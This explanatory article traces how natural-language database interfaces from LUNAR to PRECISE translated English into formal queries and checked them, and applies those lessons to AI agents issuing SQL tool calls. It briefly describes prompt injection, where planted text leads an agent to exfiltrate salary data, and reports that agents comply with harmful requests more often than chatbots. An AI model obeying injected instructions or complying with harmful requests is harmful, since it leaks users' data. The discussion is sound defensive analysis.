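# Checking the formal query before it runs, in natural-language database interfaces and AI agents

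## Requests, formal queries and the point where they can be checked

A natural-language interface to a database (NLIDB) is a program that answers requests typed in a language such as English. It translates each request into a formal query, written in a language with exact syntax and meaning, and runs that query on the database. Prototypes date from the late 1960s and early 1970s (Androutsopoulos, Ritchie and Thanisch, *Natural Language Interfaces to Databases*, 1995). The best known, Lunar, took questions about the chemistry of moon rocks. Some later systems restated the question to show users how the program had interpreted it.

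AI agents now start from the same kind of English request as natural-language database interfaces. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by issuing a series of commands to other software and reading the results. Some of those commands are database queries, and others send messages, edit files or spend money. Someone can still inspect the formal query after it is written and stop it before it runs.

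### Tables, queries and transactions

A relational database keeps its data in tables. Each row of a table describes one thing, such as an employee, and each column holds one kind of fact about it. Two small tables are enough to show how this works. They date from 1983, when Davidson and Kaplan, in *Natural Language Access to Data Bases*, used them to show how an English request can go wrong. With the abbreviations spelled out, the employees table looks like this:

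| name | salary | department |
|---|---|---|
| Adams | 30 | Inventory |
| White | 35 | Marketing |
| Brown | 25 | Sales |
| Smith | 25 | Sales |
| Pullum | 25 | Sales |

The departments table has one row for each department:

| department | manager |
|---|---|
| Sales | Jones |
| Marketing | Baker |
| Inventory | Fisher |

SQL, the standard language for relational databases, reads data with a SELECT statement. The statement lists the columns to report, the tables they come from and, after the word WHERE, a condition that the rows must meet. Suppose a user types "List the employees and their managers". Neither table holds the answer, because the database records managers by department, so the SQL has to connect the two:

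```
SELECT employees.name, departments.manager
FROM employees, departments
WHERE employees.department = departments.department;
```

In effect the database pairs each of the five employee rows with each of the three department rows, which makes fifteen pairs. It keeps the five pairs in which the department is the same and reports two columns from each:

| name | manager |
|---|---|
| Adams | Fisher |
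| White | Baker |
| Brown | Jones |
| Smith | Jones |
| Pullum | Jones |

Neither the English sentence nor the answer mentions departments. Only the SQL shows that they link employees to managers. This hardly matters for a read, but it matters a good deal for a write, an operation that changes stored data or the outside world.

In SQL, the UPDATE statement changes rows that are already there. This one raises Brown's salary to 30:

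```
UPDATE employees SET salary = 30 WHERE name = 'Brown';
```

According to the *UPDATE* page in the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database system, the statement changes the listed columns in every row that satisfies the condition. Without the WHERE condition, it would set all five salaries to 30. If the name in the condition were misspelled, the database would report zero updated rows, which PostgreSQL does not treat as an error.

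A transaction bundles several statements into one operation that happens completely or not at all. PostgreSQL's *Transactions* gives the example of a $100 payment from Alice to Bob, which takes four updates: one for each customer's balance and one for the total at each customer's branch. The program opens the transaction with BEGIN. COMMIT then makes all four changes permanent and visible to other users at once, while ROLLBACK cancels them. A program can therefore make a change, check the result and cancel it, but only if it opened the transaction first. PostgreSQL's *BEGIN* explains that each statement is otherwise its own transaction, so an UPDATE issued alone becomes permanent as soon as it succeeds. ROLLBACK also cancels only changes to the database, so it can't undo an email that the program sent during the transaction.

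### From a typed question to a tool call

An NLIDB's translation ends with the SELECT statement about managers. Many NLIDBs produced such statements in two stages. They first built a logical query, an intermediate formula that represents the request's meaning in terms of the world (employees, managers, countries), and then mapped it to the tables of a particular database.

Agents have a wider reach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as systems that pursue goals, often set by users in natural language, with tools such as memory, a web browser and a computer interface, and with much less oversight or help from people. An agent acts through tool calls. A tool call is a structured message, with a function name and arguments, by which the agent asks software to act. One of the examples in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a published standard for connecting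 language models to outside software, is a tool named execute_sql, which takes a region and an SQL query. An agent working on the question about managers could send this:

```
{
  "name": "execute_sql",
  "arguments": {
    "region": "us-west1",
    "query": "SELECT employees.name, departments.manager
              FROM employees, departments
              WHERE employees.department = departments.department"
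  }
}
```

The model writes the message and a client program passes it to the server that offers the tool. The server runs the query, and the client hands the result back to the model, which may then issue another call. The SQL inside the message is the same SQL that an NLIDB would have produced, and the path is the same too:

request → formal query → check → execution → result

An NLIDB turns a request into a formal query and runs it once per question, but an agent may do this dozens of times in one task, and the user typed only the first request.

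The check is the only step the system can skip and still return the list of managers. The Model Context Protocol recommends a check but does not require one. Under the protocol, there "SHOULD" always be a person able to deny a tool call, and client programs "SHOULD" show users a tool's inputs before sending them. Client developers can choose the form of the interaction.

### Why the check comes at the formal query

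A check on the request would come earlier but could establish much less, because English sentences often have more than one meaning. In "List all employees in the division making shoes", an example that Androutsopoulos and colleagues borrow from an earlier survey, the whole division may make shoes, or only certain employees in it. Formal queries, in the survey's words, "never have multiple meanings". The query's condition tests a fact about either divisions or employees, and anyone who can read the query can see which.

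In *A Formal Semantics of SQL Queries, Its Validation, and Applications*, Guagliardo and Libkin (2017) define the meaning of a query in the core of SQL as a function that takes a database and produces a table, so the same query on the same data always gives the same result. But the official definition of SQL is written in English, and vendors interpret parts of it differently. Guagliardo and Libkin give the example of a query with a repeated column name, which PostgreSQL accepts and some commercial systems reject. In *How “Standard” is the SQL Standard?*, they warn that even simple statements may produce different results on different systems. Writes can be unpredictable even on one system. When a PostgreSQL UPDATE takes its new values from a second table and several rows there match, PostgreSQL uses only one of them, and its documentation describes the choice as "not readily predictable".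 So a formal query has one meaning on a given system, with some documented exceptions, which leaves much less doubt than there was about the shoes.

A query can have only one meaning and still be easy to misread. Guagliardo and Libkin give three SQL queries that look interchangeable, all for finding the rows of table R that are absent from table S. When R holds the value 1 and a null (SQL's marker for a missing value) and S holds only a null, the query with NOT IN returns nothing, the one with NOT EXISTS returns both rows, and the one with EXCEPT returns only the 1. A reviewer who knows SQL moderately well could approve any of the three while expecting the result of another.

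Software can also parse a formal query into its operation, tables, columns and condition. A program can then tell a SELECT from an UPDATE, confirm that every column exists and compare the statement with the user's rights. PostgreSQL, for instance, requires a specific privilege to update a table or the columns being changed. These checks work only if the program parses the SQL inside the tool call. The declared input format for execute_sql requires only that the query be text, so a check of the tool call's format alone will pass any SQL, including a statement that deletes the employees table.

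The query also exists before it has any effect. An UPDATE that would give all five employees the same salary changes nothing until the database executes it, so rejecting it before then causes only a short delay.

### What can be wrong at the checkpoint

A query that reaches the check can be wrong in four ways, and a reviewer needs different knowledge to find each one.

The program may have misread the request. Androutsopoulos and colleagues relay a case in which a user typed "titles of employees in los angeles" and an early NLIDB reported the state where each employee worked, because it matched "in" to the postal code for Indiana. That output looked odd, but a misreading often produces output that looks normal, and they point out that users may find it hard to tell that the system has answered a different question. Comparing the query with the request is enough to expose a misreading if the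 person comparing them can read the query.

The same comparison reveals no error when the request itself is ambiguous. "Which minority and female applicants know Fortran?" may be about women who belong to a minority, or about everyone who is either a woman or a member of a minority. The two readings produce different queries, and both are faithful translations. Only the user can choose between them, and may not think of the other reading unless somebody points it out.

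A query can also have side effects, which are changes the user did not ask for that come with the requested one. For example, a request to give Brown a new manager can give Smith and Pullum a new manager as well. Whether that happens, and to how many people, depends on who else works in Brown's department. The request and the query do not contain that information, so the reviewer needs the data or a preview of what the statement would do to it.

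A query can also serve somebody other than the user. Agents read web pages, emails and database rows, and an attacker can place text there that the agent mistakes for instructions, which is known as prompt injection. The resulting query may be unambiguous, free of side effects and an exact translation of what the attacker wrote. A SELECT that fetches every salary looks the same whether the list goes to the payroll office or to a stranger. To catch it, a reviewer has to know what the user originally asked for and where the result will go next. The Model Context Protocol advises client programs to show users a tool's inputs in order to avoid "malicious or accidental data exfiltration". The problem hardly arose for an NLIDB that took instructions only from the user's keyboard.

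### Who checks, and what has changed

A person can check the query by reading either the SQL or a read-back, which restates the SQL in plain language or a diagram. Liu and Xu (2025), in *NLI4DB*, a survey of recent NLIDBs, note that users tend to prefer an interface that lets them confirm the generated query. The user knows what the request meant, which no software does, but may know little about SQL or how the tables are related.

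A program can also check queries against fixed rules. Davidson and Kaplan mention a constraint that no employee may earn more than $45,000, and a program can reject every update that breaks it. That rule can't help decide whether Brown was the right employee to get the raise. A second language model could try to decide this by reading the request and the query and judging whether they match. It can handle wording that no rule-writer foresaw, but it can also make the same mistake as the model that wrote the query.

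Checking the query was easier in older NLIDBs. Handwritten rules determined which sentences the program accepted and what query each one produced, so the program rejected many requests it could not handle. Few of these systems allowed writes. A mistaken SELECT can cause harm if somebody acts on the wrong answer, but it does not change the tables.

An agent's translator is a model trained on data. It will produce a query for almost any sentence and may give no sign when the query is wrong. Liu and Xu observe that because large language models are opaque, it is difficult to establish whether the results match what the user intended. It is also unwise to rely on the model to refuse harmful requests. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents are often more likely to comply with such requests than the same models are when they run as chatbots,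 and immature safety practices have already led to incidents.

Agents also write to databases, and Davidson and Kaplan explain why writes are harder than reads. A well-formed question gets the same answer however the program maps it onto the underlying tables, but two mappings of the same update can leave the database in different states that both satisfy the wording of the request. It is an open question whether a checkpoint developed for hand-written rules and reads still works for writes produced by a learned translator.

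## How hand-built systems turned English into a query

The earliest handwritten rules for turning English into a query could be crude. Androutsopoulos and colleagues sketch one for a table of countries. If a request contains the word "capital" and later the name of a country, the system reports that country's capital. The rule works for both "What is the capital of Italy?" and "Could you please tell me what is the capital of Italy?". A second rule reports every capital when "capital" comes before the word "country". A user who asks "Is it true that the capital of each country is Athens?" gets a list of capitals, because the rule checks only for those two words.

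Later systems analyzed the whole sentence. By the mid-1990s most of them did so in stages, with a logical query in the middle.

### From the sentence to the SQL

Masque, an experimental system that reused code from the earlier system CHAT-80, worked in these stages. Its version Masque/SQL produced SQL. Androutsopoulos and colleagues use Masque to trace the question "What is the capital of each country bordering Greece?" through every stage.

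A parser first works out the grammatical structure. It uses rules, for instance that a sentence can consist of a noun phrase and a verb phrase, to build a tree showing which words belong together. Here "bordering Greece" belongs to "country", and "each country bordering Greece" belongs to "capital".

A semantic interpreter then turns the tree into a logical query. It relies on a lexicon, a dictionary in which somebody has written a small formula for each word. The formula for "capital" is capital_of(Capital, Country), the one for "country" is is_country(Country), and the one for the verb "to border" is borders(Country1, Country2). Names that start with a capital letter are variables. Further rules combine these formulas according to the shape of the tree, and in some systems every grammar rule has its own rule for combining meanings. The result is:

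```
answer([Capital, Country]) :-
    is_country(Country),
    borders(Country, greece),
    capital_of(Capital, Country).
```

This formula finds every country that borders Greece and pairs it with its capital. CHAT-80 could run such formulas directly, with no further translation, because the program and its data were both written in Prolog, a logic-programming language.

A relational database needs one more stage, because the formula mentions no tables or columns. The person who sets up the system links each predicate (is_country, borders and capital_of) to a piece of SQL:

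| predicate | linked SQL |
|---|---|
| is_country(Country) | SELECT country FROM countries_table |
| borders(Country1, Country2) | SELECT country1, country2 FROM borders_table |
| capital_of(Capital, Country) | SELECT capital, country FROM countries_table |

The first link means that something counts as a country if it appears in the country column of that table. A query generator then puts the pieces together. The variable Country occurs in all three predicates, so the columns behind it must hold the same value, and this becomes the condition that connects the two tables. The constant "greece" becomes a condition on the second column of the borders table:

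```
SELECT capital, country
FROM countries_table, borders_table
WHERE country = country1
AND country2 = 'Greece';
```

The last stage can introduce its own errors. This SQL looks for Greece only in the second column of the borders table, so it needs each border listed in both orders, as the one between France and Germany is in the survey's sample rows. If the table listed the border between Greece and Bulgaria only once, with Greece first, the answer would leave out Sofia, and someone who checked only the logical query would not find the error.

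The SQL can also be structured very differently from the English. Copestake and Sparck Jones (1990), in *Natural Language Interfaces to Databases*, take the question "Who teaches Smith mathematics?" and a university database with no table for teaching. Their SQL uses the table of people twice, once for the lecturer and once for the student, and connects the two through the courses and the enrollments. The verb "teaches" accounts for three joins between tables. Someone had to define it that way and record that Basic Maths and Algebra both count as mathematics. Copestake and Sparck Jones consider hiding the database's structure like this the main benefit of a natural-language interface, more than sparing users the syntax of SQL.

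### Rejecting questions that make no sense

These systems could use the logical query to check a question's meaning before generating any SQL. Masque had a world model that sorted the things in its domain into classes. In a business application, the model divided persons into clients and employees, and employees into technicians, salespersons and managers. It also restricted each predicate to certain classes.

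Suppose the database holds salaries for employees only, and a user asks "What is the salary of each client?". The logical query is well formed:

```
answer([Salary, Person]) :-
    is_client(Person),
    salary_of(Salary, Person).
```

It would return an empty table if run as SQL, and the user would have to guess why. The first predicate requires Person to be a client and the second requires Person to be an employee. Neither class contains the other in the world model, so the program can report a mismatch instead of running the query. "What is the salary of each technician?" passes the check because every technician is an employee.

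The system can use the same world model to choose between two readings of a sentence. In "List all employees in a company with a driving licence", the licence could belong to the employees or to the company. The parser allows both readings, and their logical queries differ in one line, which is has(Employee, Driv_lic) in the first and has(Company, Driv_lic) in the second. If the world model allows only persons to have driving licences, only the first query passes the check. With "an export licence" instead, the system would probably choose the second.

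The check depends on the model being accurate. Rejecting the question about clients assumes that no employee is also a client, so it would be a mistake in a company that sells to its own staff. The check also doesn't help when both readings are possible, as with the division making shoes. Some questions need knowledge beyond classes. In the university database, each course has exactly one lecturer. Copestake and Sparck Jones argue that if a user asks "Which course has more than one lecturer?", the interface should explain this constraint instead of running the query, even though the SQL would be valid.

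### LUNAR, LADDER and the systems that followed

LUNAR, the moon-rock system, had a formal query language of its own. Woods (1978), in *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering*, gives this expression for printing every sample that contains silicon:

```
(FOR EVERY X1 / (SEQ SAMPLES) :
    (CONTAIN X1 OVERALL SILICON) ; (PRINTOUT X1))
```

The slash comes before the class to search, the colon before a restriction on it, and the semicolon before the action to take on each match. CONTAIN and PRINTOUT were small programs, so the expression represented the request's meaning and could also be run as written. The notation also distinguished readings that are easy to confuse in English. "Every sample contains some element" allows a different element for each sample, while "There is some element that every sample contains" requires one element common to all. The order of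 the quantifiers in the expression shows which reading is meant.

LUNAR translated sentences using rules such as S:CONTAIN, which applied when the subject was a sample, the verb was "have" or "contain", and the object was a chemical element, oxide or isotope. The rule translated "S10046 contains silicon", where S10046 is the number of a rock sample, into the CONTAIN predicate with the sample and LUNAR's code for silicon filled in.

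In a 1971 demonstration of a preliminary version, LUNAR understood and correctly answered 78% of the questions. Another 12% failed because of clerical errors, such as mistakes in dictionary entries, and 10% because of significant problems in parsing or interpretation. The questioners had no instructions about wording, but all their questions concerned the contents of the database, and the 78% figure excludes comparatives, which LUNAR could not yet handle. According to Woods, the system never got a full test in operational use. Figures like these were rare at the time. In the doctoral thesis *Evaluation of Natural Language Processors*, Tennant complained that evaluations so far had been unsystematic and incomplete.

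LUNAR could also change its database, and interpreted commands went straight to the program that executed them, with no checkpoint in between. Woods remarks that a more intelligent system, like a person, would not automatically carry out a command it understood.

Other systems of the 1970s put knowledge of their subject directly into the grammar. Burton's *Semantic grammar* presents this as an engineering technique for limited domains. A semantic grammar uses categories such as "specimen", "substance" and "radiation" instead of "noun phrase" and "verb". In the survey's example, the grammar allows only a substance after "contains", so it rejects "which rock contains light", which a purely syntactic grammar would accept and leave for a later stage to catch. The categories can also identify the right table, so building the query takes fewer steps.

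PLANES, a front end for a large database (Waltz, Finin and colleagues, *The PLANES System*), used a semantic grammar. So did LADDER, a system for naval command data spread over several computers. LADDER had three layers of software between its users and the databases, the first of which handled the English (Hendrix, Sacerdoti and colleagues, 1978, *Developing A Natural Language Interface To Complex Data*).

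LADDER also shows the weakness of the technique. *Mechanical Intelligence* (1979), by LADDER's developers Moore, Haas and colleagues, says that such a grammar might accept "Who is the Kennedy commanded by?" but reject "Who is the Kennedy owned by?", even though it handles both questions in the active voice. Commanding and owning belonged to different categories, so one general rule for passive sentences was hard to state. And because the categories were naval, moving to another subject meant rewriting the whole grammar.

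An intermediate logical query avoids much of this work. The English grammar can stay the same across subjects, and when only the database changes, only the mapping has to change. The Essex system went further and translated each question through five logical notations before producing SQL. TEAM's designers wanted database administrators to be able to configure it without knowing linguistics. In one session, TEAM collected facts about a table of computer chips by prompting for synonyms for "processor", the pronoun that fits it, and whether one can say "Who are the processors?" (the answer was no).

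### Predictable translation and refusal

None of these programs learned its rules from data, so the same sentence gave the same query each time if the rules and the preceding conversation were the same. LADDER's users could change the rules by adding their own words and phrases with a DEFINE command. They could also type fragments. After "What is the length of the Santa Inez", a user could enter just "the beam and draft", and LADDER filled in the rest from the previous question and printed the completed sentence.

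When a query was wrong, a developer could trace the fault from a condition in the SQL to the predicate that produced it, and from there to a lexicon entry or a rule like S:CONTAIN. Correcting that entry or rule corrected the query for every later question that used it.

A sentence outside the grammar usually produced no query, so there was nothing to check or run. Templeton and Burger write in *Problems in Natural-Language Interface to DSMS with Examples from EUFID* that the analysis in their system, EUFID, "either succeeds or fails completely". This was safe for the user but often unhelpful. If EUFID recognized every word in a question but could not connect them, it had no way to identify the cause.

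In one Navy trial of LADDER, 23% of the queries contained a typing error, so refusing every irregular query would have been hard on users. LADDER corrected spelling automatically, and new users seemed to like that feature best. EUFID let the user pick the right word, which is slower but requires less guessing.

A system that translated predictably could make the same mistake every time. The survey describes PRE, a system that always attached a relative clause to the nearest available noun. Asked for an employee "hired by a recruiter whose salary is greater than $3,000", PRE applied the salary condition to the recruiter, even if the user meant the employee's salary. Another common rule of thumb followed word order, so it read "Has every student taken some course?" as allowing each student a different course. A user who meant a single course taken by every student would get an answer to a different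 question.

Templeton and Burger describe a case in which a system interprets a question correctly but still returns a wrong answer. A user asks which incidents a site reported while a certain software release was installed. The database dates incidents by day but releases only by month, so the answer includes incidents from earlier in the month, before the installation, and the user can't tell this from the output. A few systems paraphrased the query for the user to confirm, and RENDEZVOUS did not run it until the user was satisfied.

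### What PRECISE proved

Popescu, Etzioni and Kautz (2003), in *Towards a Theory of Natural Language Interfaces to Databases*, set out to define a class of questions that a program could translate with a guarantee. They argued that users would forgive an interface that asked for a rephrasing much sooner than one that misunderstood them. Their system, PRECISE, divides a question into tokens, each a word or group of words that matches something in the database: a table, a column or a value. It drops words such as "the". A question is semantically tractable if it contains a question word such as "what" and the program can split it into distinct tokens that meet these conditions:

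- Each token matches one database element, and no two tokens share an element.
- Each token that names a column pairs with a value from that column, and the grammar of the sentence connects the two.
- Each token that names a table connects in the same way to one of that table's columns or values.

A value can stand without its column. In "French restaurants", nobody has to say "cuisine".

One of their examples is "What are the HP jobs on a Unix system?", asked of a table of jobs with columns for description, platform and company. "HP" is ambiguous, since it occurs in the database both as a company and as a platform. "System" is a synonym for the platform column, and that column can take only one value. If HP were the platform, "Unix" would have nothing left to match. So HP must be the company:

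```
SELECT DISTINCT Description FROM JOB
WHERE Company = 'HP' AND Platform = 'Unix';
```

PRECISE finds this by treating it as a maximum-flow problem. Each value token sends one unit of flow through a matching value and column, and each column can carry only one unit. There are three value tokens, including "what", which stands for the description to report. All three units get through if HP is the company, but only two do if HP is the platform.

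The theorem is that, given a lexicon and a function that identifies which words the grammar connects, PRECISE is sound and complete for every semantically tractable question. It returns only valid mappings (soundness) and all of them (completeness). Completeness matters for ambiguous questions. In "What are the systems analyst jobs in Austin?", "systems analyst" may be one job title, or "systems" may be a field and "analyst" the title. PRECISE finds both readings and asks the user to choose. It rejects any question that is not semantically tractable.

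The theorem guarantees a mapping's validity only relative to the lexicon and the parse, and does not establish that those are correct. A follow-up by Popescu, Armanasu and colleagues, *Modern Natural Language Interfaces to Databases*, explains that someone who uses a term differently from the lexicon will get a wrong interpretation, and that missing constraints can let in extra interpretations.

On three test databases with several hundred questions each, PRECISE answered 97% of the questions about restaurants, 88% of those about jobs and 77.5% of those about geography. These figures are also the percentages of questions that were tractable, because Popescu, Etzioni and Kautz identified tractable questions by running PRECISE. Every query it produced matched the one an expert had written by hand. It refused "What are some of the neighborhoods of Chicago?" because "neighborhood" was not in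 its lexicon. The two systems they compared it with, Microsoft's English Query and an interface that had learned from examples, skipped the parts of a question they could not parse, so they sometimes gave wrong answers. When graduate students supplied 70 new questions per database, the learned interface's precision fell by 5.6% on average, while PRECISE again made no mistakes.

The follow-up tested PRECISE on 448 questions about air travel and found that its accuracy depended heavily on the parse. With a standard parser trained on newspaper text, which took the "list" in "List all flights" for a noun, PRECISE got 61.9% of the questions right. The researchers then retrained the parser on 150 questions that they had labeled with parts of speech, and let PRECISE override the parser's output when it conflicted with the lexicon. Accuracy rose to 94.0%. When they corrected every parse by hand,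 it reached 95.8%, and the remaining questions failed because PRECISE lacked knowledge, such as that "after midnight Thursday" means early on Friday. These scores count a question as correct if the right query was among the one or two that PRECISE returned. When it could return only one query, its best score with automatic parsing was about 89%.

### The cost of narrow coverage

Users could not tell which questions a system could handle. Masque could answer "What are the capitals of the countries bordering the Baltic and bordering Sweden?" but not the same question without the second "bordering". Someone who tried the first version would expect the second to work, and someone who started with the second might give up on questions that Masque could handle. After a refusal, users also could not tell whether the wording was at fault or the information was missing. Androutsopoulos and colleagues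 report that people kept rephrasing salary questions to systems that held no salary data.

In one Navy trial of LADDER, nineteen students at the Naval Postgraduate School learned the system from a workbook about a Pacific database, but the system was connected to one for the Atlantic and the Mediterranean. Many of their questions failed because the database didn't contain the data they asked for. Moore and colleagues responded by adding an error message that named any word missing from LADDER's vocabulary, so that users would stop rewording the rest of the question. They estimated that the revised LADDER would handle about 90% of the questions from the other Navy trial, though they had already seen those questions when they revised it.

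Menus can show users the limits of what a system understands. In NLMENU, users built each question from lists of words on the screen. The lists offered only words that could continue the sentence, so the system could translate every finished question. Longer questions required a tedious search through the menus.

Setting up an NLIDB also took a lot of work. Hendrix and Lewis (1981), in *Transportable Natural-Language Interfaces To Databases*, write that each new database typically required considerable effort from a specially trained computer professional. EUFID's designers had hoped that customers would build their own applications, but the development staff handcrafted the tables for all three applications, and even with practice a new application took several staff-months. English Query still needed more than 15 hours of setup per database in 2003, whereas PRECISE drew most of its lexicon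 from the database automatically.

The benefit of this effort was uncertain. In one experiment described in the survey, 55 people, from novices to programmers, queried a database using SQL, a graphical interface and an NLIDB. None of the three was best overall, although the NLIDB seemed better for queries that combined many tables.

In 1985 the consultancy Ovum predicted that natural-language interfaces would be a standard option for database software by 1987. IBM withdrew its product, LanguageAccess, in 1992, and a decade after the forecast Androutsopoulos and colleagues still called such interfaces "research or exotic systems". Copestake and Sparck Jones thought the most successful use of natural-language interfaces so far was in adventure games, where working out which commands the program accepts is part of the puzzle.

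## Telling the user what the system understood

When an NLIDB rejected a question, the user knew something had gone wrong, but a misread question usually produced an ordinary-looking answer. For example, a user who asked for employees hired since 1980 might not notice that the list showed those hired before then.

People who write formal queries by hand have the same problem. In the language Query by Example, users fill in blank copies of the database's tables. In a 1975 study of the language, Thomas and Gould found that 27% of the queries they analyzed were valid but did not match the question the user had in mind. Lowden and De Roeck cited the study in their 1986 paper, *The REMIT System for Paraphrasing Relational Query Expressions into Natural Language*.

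*Validation of Queries to a Relational Data Base* (Hainline, 1986) describes a similar experiment that Reisner ran in 1977, in which about one query in ten ran but returned the wrong answer. Programmers wrote many more correct queries than non-programmers, but the share of these errors barely differed between the groups (10.2% to 11.5%). Reisner considered them less serious than malformed queries, which showed that the user had not understood the language's syntax. Hainline disagrees because a wrong answer can go unnoticed, whereas the computer rejects a malformed query.

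The gap between 27% and 10% probably means little. Stohr, Turner and colleagues (1982) warn in *Research in Natural Language Retrieval Systems* that experiments like these used different people, training and tasks. Individual scores in the Query by Example study also ranged from 33% to 93%. In both experiments, people wrote the queries themselves. With an NLIDB, the system's misreadings add to its users' mistakes.

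### Systems that asked first and systems that ran the query

E. F. Codd, who developed the relational model of databases, wanted the program to check its interpretation with the user. In a passage that Hainline quotes, he argued that a natural-language query system must "talk back" in the user's own language, but in a more precise style. Codd described RENDEZVOUS, an experimental system for casual users, in 1974 and again with a team in *RENDEZVOUS Version 1* (Codd, Arnold and colleagues, 1978). The system asked the user questions to fill gaps in the request and settle ambiguities, and it sent the formal query to the database only after the user accepted its interpretation.

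This made a correct interpretation more likely, but Stohr and colleagues note two costs. The dialogue slowed users down, and the system needed a component that could write English as well as one that could read it. RENDEZVOUS kept the writing simple by filling slots in fixed templates, as McKeown explains in *Paraphrasing Questions Using Given and New Information* (1983). Other systems took a quicker route, and several ran the query without showing the user anything first:

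| system | what the user saw | source |
|---|---|---|
| RENDEZVOUS | a dialogue, with the query on hold until the user was satisfied | Templeton and Burger |
| TORUS | a dialogue to specify the question and settle ambiguities | Templeton and Burger |
| PLANES | a clarification dialogue before the query reached the database | Stohr and colleagues |
| CO-OP | an English paraphrase before the search, and the formal query on request | McKeown |
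| TQA | the SQL turned back into English | Androutsopoulos and colleagues |
| INTELLECT | a formal restatement of the request | Stohr and colleagues |
| ASK | the question with its pronouns spelled out, above the answer | Androutsopoulos and colleagues |
| USL | only the answer, unless the user chose to see the SQL first | Stohr and colleagues |
| ROBOT | only the answer, unless the system could not proceed without asking | Stohr and colleagues |

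ASK showed its restatement with the answer, so the user could notice a misreading only after the query had run. In one dialogue, the user asked whether any ship had an unknown destination and then typed "What is it?". ASK printed the second question with "the ship whose destination is unknown" in place of "it", followed by the ship's name. If ASK had picked the wrong ship, the user could have seen why.

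USL also let users check its interpretation afterwards. When it found more than one valid structure for a sentence, it ran an SQL query for each and left the user to pick the right result. Parlance, a commercial NLIDB, similarly answered a question about the average salary of two ethnic groups with an average for each group and then one for both groups combined. Running both versions of a read only takes extra computing time, but running both versions of a write would change the data before the user had chosen between them.

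### Why the SQL alone was not enough

USL's option to print the SQL helped only users who knew some SQL. McKeown did not expect CO-OP's casual users to understand a formal query, so the paraphrase was their only way to check for errors.

SQL can be hard to check even for people who know it. Ezeife (1988), in *Design of a Suitable Target Language for Natural Language Interfaces*, points out that it has no direct way to express "every" and uses a double negative instead. "Which company supplies every department?" could become:

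```
SELECT companies.name FROM companies
WHERE NOT EXISTS (
  SELECT * FROM departments
  WHERE NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT * FROM supplies
    WHERE supplies.company = companies.name
    AND supplies.department = departments.department));
```

The literal reading of this query is "companies for which there is no department that they do not supply." A reviewer who overlooks one NOT will think the query answers a different question.

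TQA, an English interface to IBM's SQL products, translated the SQL back into English so that users could check it. *Q-TRANS* (Mueckstein, 1983) describes a program intended for this purpose, which paraphrased formal queries in English. Ezeife instead proposed translating the user's English into a short program with loops and simple SQL statements, which database administrators and programmers could check more easily. This would still leave out users who do not program.

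### How REMIT turned a query into English

REMIT, a program from the University of Essex, produced read-backs of queries written in Querymaster, a query language from the computer company ICL. Users could write these queries themselves or type a question into an experimental English interface, which generated the query.

A separate program first converted the query into relational calculus, a logical notation that puts the data to report on the left and the condition on the right. A request for the names of customers in London looks like this:

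```
{ (CUSTOMER.CUST-NAME) : (CUSTOMER.ADDRESS = 'LONDON') }
```

Relational calculus can exactly express the retrievals that most query languages allow, so a programmer would only have to write a new converter to support another language.

REMIT then parsed the formula and chose a focus, the table that the English description would start with. To choose it, REMIT needed a model of the database that someone had prepared in advance. The model linked the tables and gave each link a direction and some words. For example, the link from orders to customers had the verb "place", because customers place orders. The focus was the table from which REMIT could reach all the others in the query by following the links. The description of a query about orders and customers therefore always started with the orders.

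In the third step, REMIT described the focus and the conditions on it, then followed a link to the next table and described that table in the same way. The model supplied the wording, so < became "cheaper than" for prices, "before" for dates and "smaller than" for ordinary numbers. Finally, REMIT assembled the phrases into English and laid them out on the screen.

Lowden and De Roeck trace these steps for a query that lists warehouse codes, bin numbers and the value of the stock. The query's output list does not name the product table, but REMIT makes it the focus. The read-back starts with products that are physically in stock, then adds that their reorder quantity must be below 100 and their warehouse's location must come after "London" in the alphabet. It then lists what the program will show, defines stock value as quantity times unit price and gives the sort order. In the query, the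 condition on location is `warehouse.locn > 'London'`, which a casual user might not recognize as alphabetical.

REMIT could not describe every valid query. If a query asks for customer names and warehouse codes but does not connect them, the database returns every possible pair. Lowden and De Roeck remark that even a person would struggle to describe this except as a list of all combinations. Such a failure can be useful, because a missing connection is often a mistake, and a paraphraser that finds no link between two tables can warn the user. The earlier query for employees and their managers would lack this connection without its WHERE condition.

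### Keeping the brackets

Conditions that combine "and" with "or" caused a different problem. Lowden and De Roeck use this example, in which each letter stands for a condition:

```
a and (b and (c or (d and e)))
```

A formula with brackets can become ambiguous when it is restated as a plain sentence without them, such as "a and b and c or d and e". Suppose the query selects employees for a posting abroad, and the conditions are that the employee works in Sales (a), has been there for a year (b), speaks French (c), speaks Spanish (d) and has lived in Spain (e). The formula requires everyone selected to work in Sales, so it excludes somebody in Marketing who speaks Spanish and has lived in Spain. But the plain sentence can also mean "(a and b and c) or (d and e)", which includes that person. SQL groups terms joined by AND before it applies OR, so the unbracketed condition would have this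 second meaning.

Lowden and De Roeck considered marking the groups with punctuation and with words such as "either" and "all three of the following", but this made the text illegible. They gave up on a single sentence and used indentation:

```
a
and b
and either
    c
    or d and e
```

The first two conditions now clearly apply to everyone, because the "or" separates only c, on one line, from d and e, together on the next.

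Indentation preserves the query's logic, but the words can still be ambiguous. Lowden and De Roeck note that users with different backgrounds may understand the same word differently, and they concentrated on ambiguities that would change which rows the query returned. They tested REMIT on sample queries prepared with ICL and found that it could produce readable English for many kinds of query, but the tests didn't measure how often users would notice a mistake.

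### What the read-back describes

CO-OP generated its paraphrase from the parse tree of the user's question instead of the formal query. This made it easier to produce good English, because the parse tree keeps the question's grammar. The main difficulty was to avoid repeating the question along with its ambiguity. McKeown gives the example "Which students read books on computers dating from the '60s?". CO-OP split such a question into parts and added either "those computers date from the '60s" or "those books date from the '60s", depending on how it had interpreted the question. If a question had no such modifying phrases, the paraphrase could be identical to it.

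The paraphrase could also reveal smaller shifts in meaning. The system would paraphrase "Which programmers worked on oceanography projects in 1972?" as a question about projects in 1972 and the programmers who worked on them. The date now applies to the projects instead of the work, so the answer might include a programmer who joined one of them in 1973. An attentive user could notice this and rephrase the question.

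But a parse tree comes early in the translation. Lowden and De Roeck warn that a paraphrase made from it may describe a question the database can't evaluate, so the user may approve something that never runs. Even if the query runs, the paraphrase won't show any mistake made after parsing. In the earlier question about countries bordering Greece, the logical query was correct but the SQL searched only one of two columns, so a paraphrase made before the SQL was generated would not have revealed the mistake.

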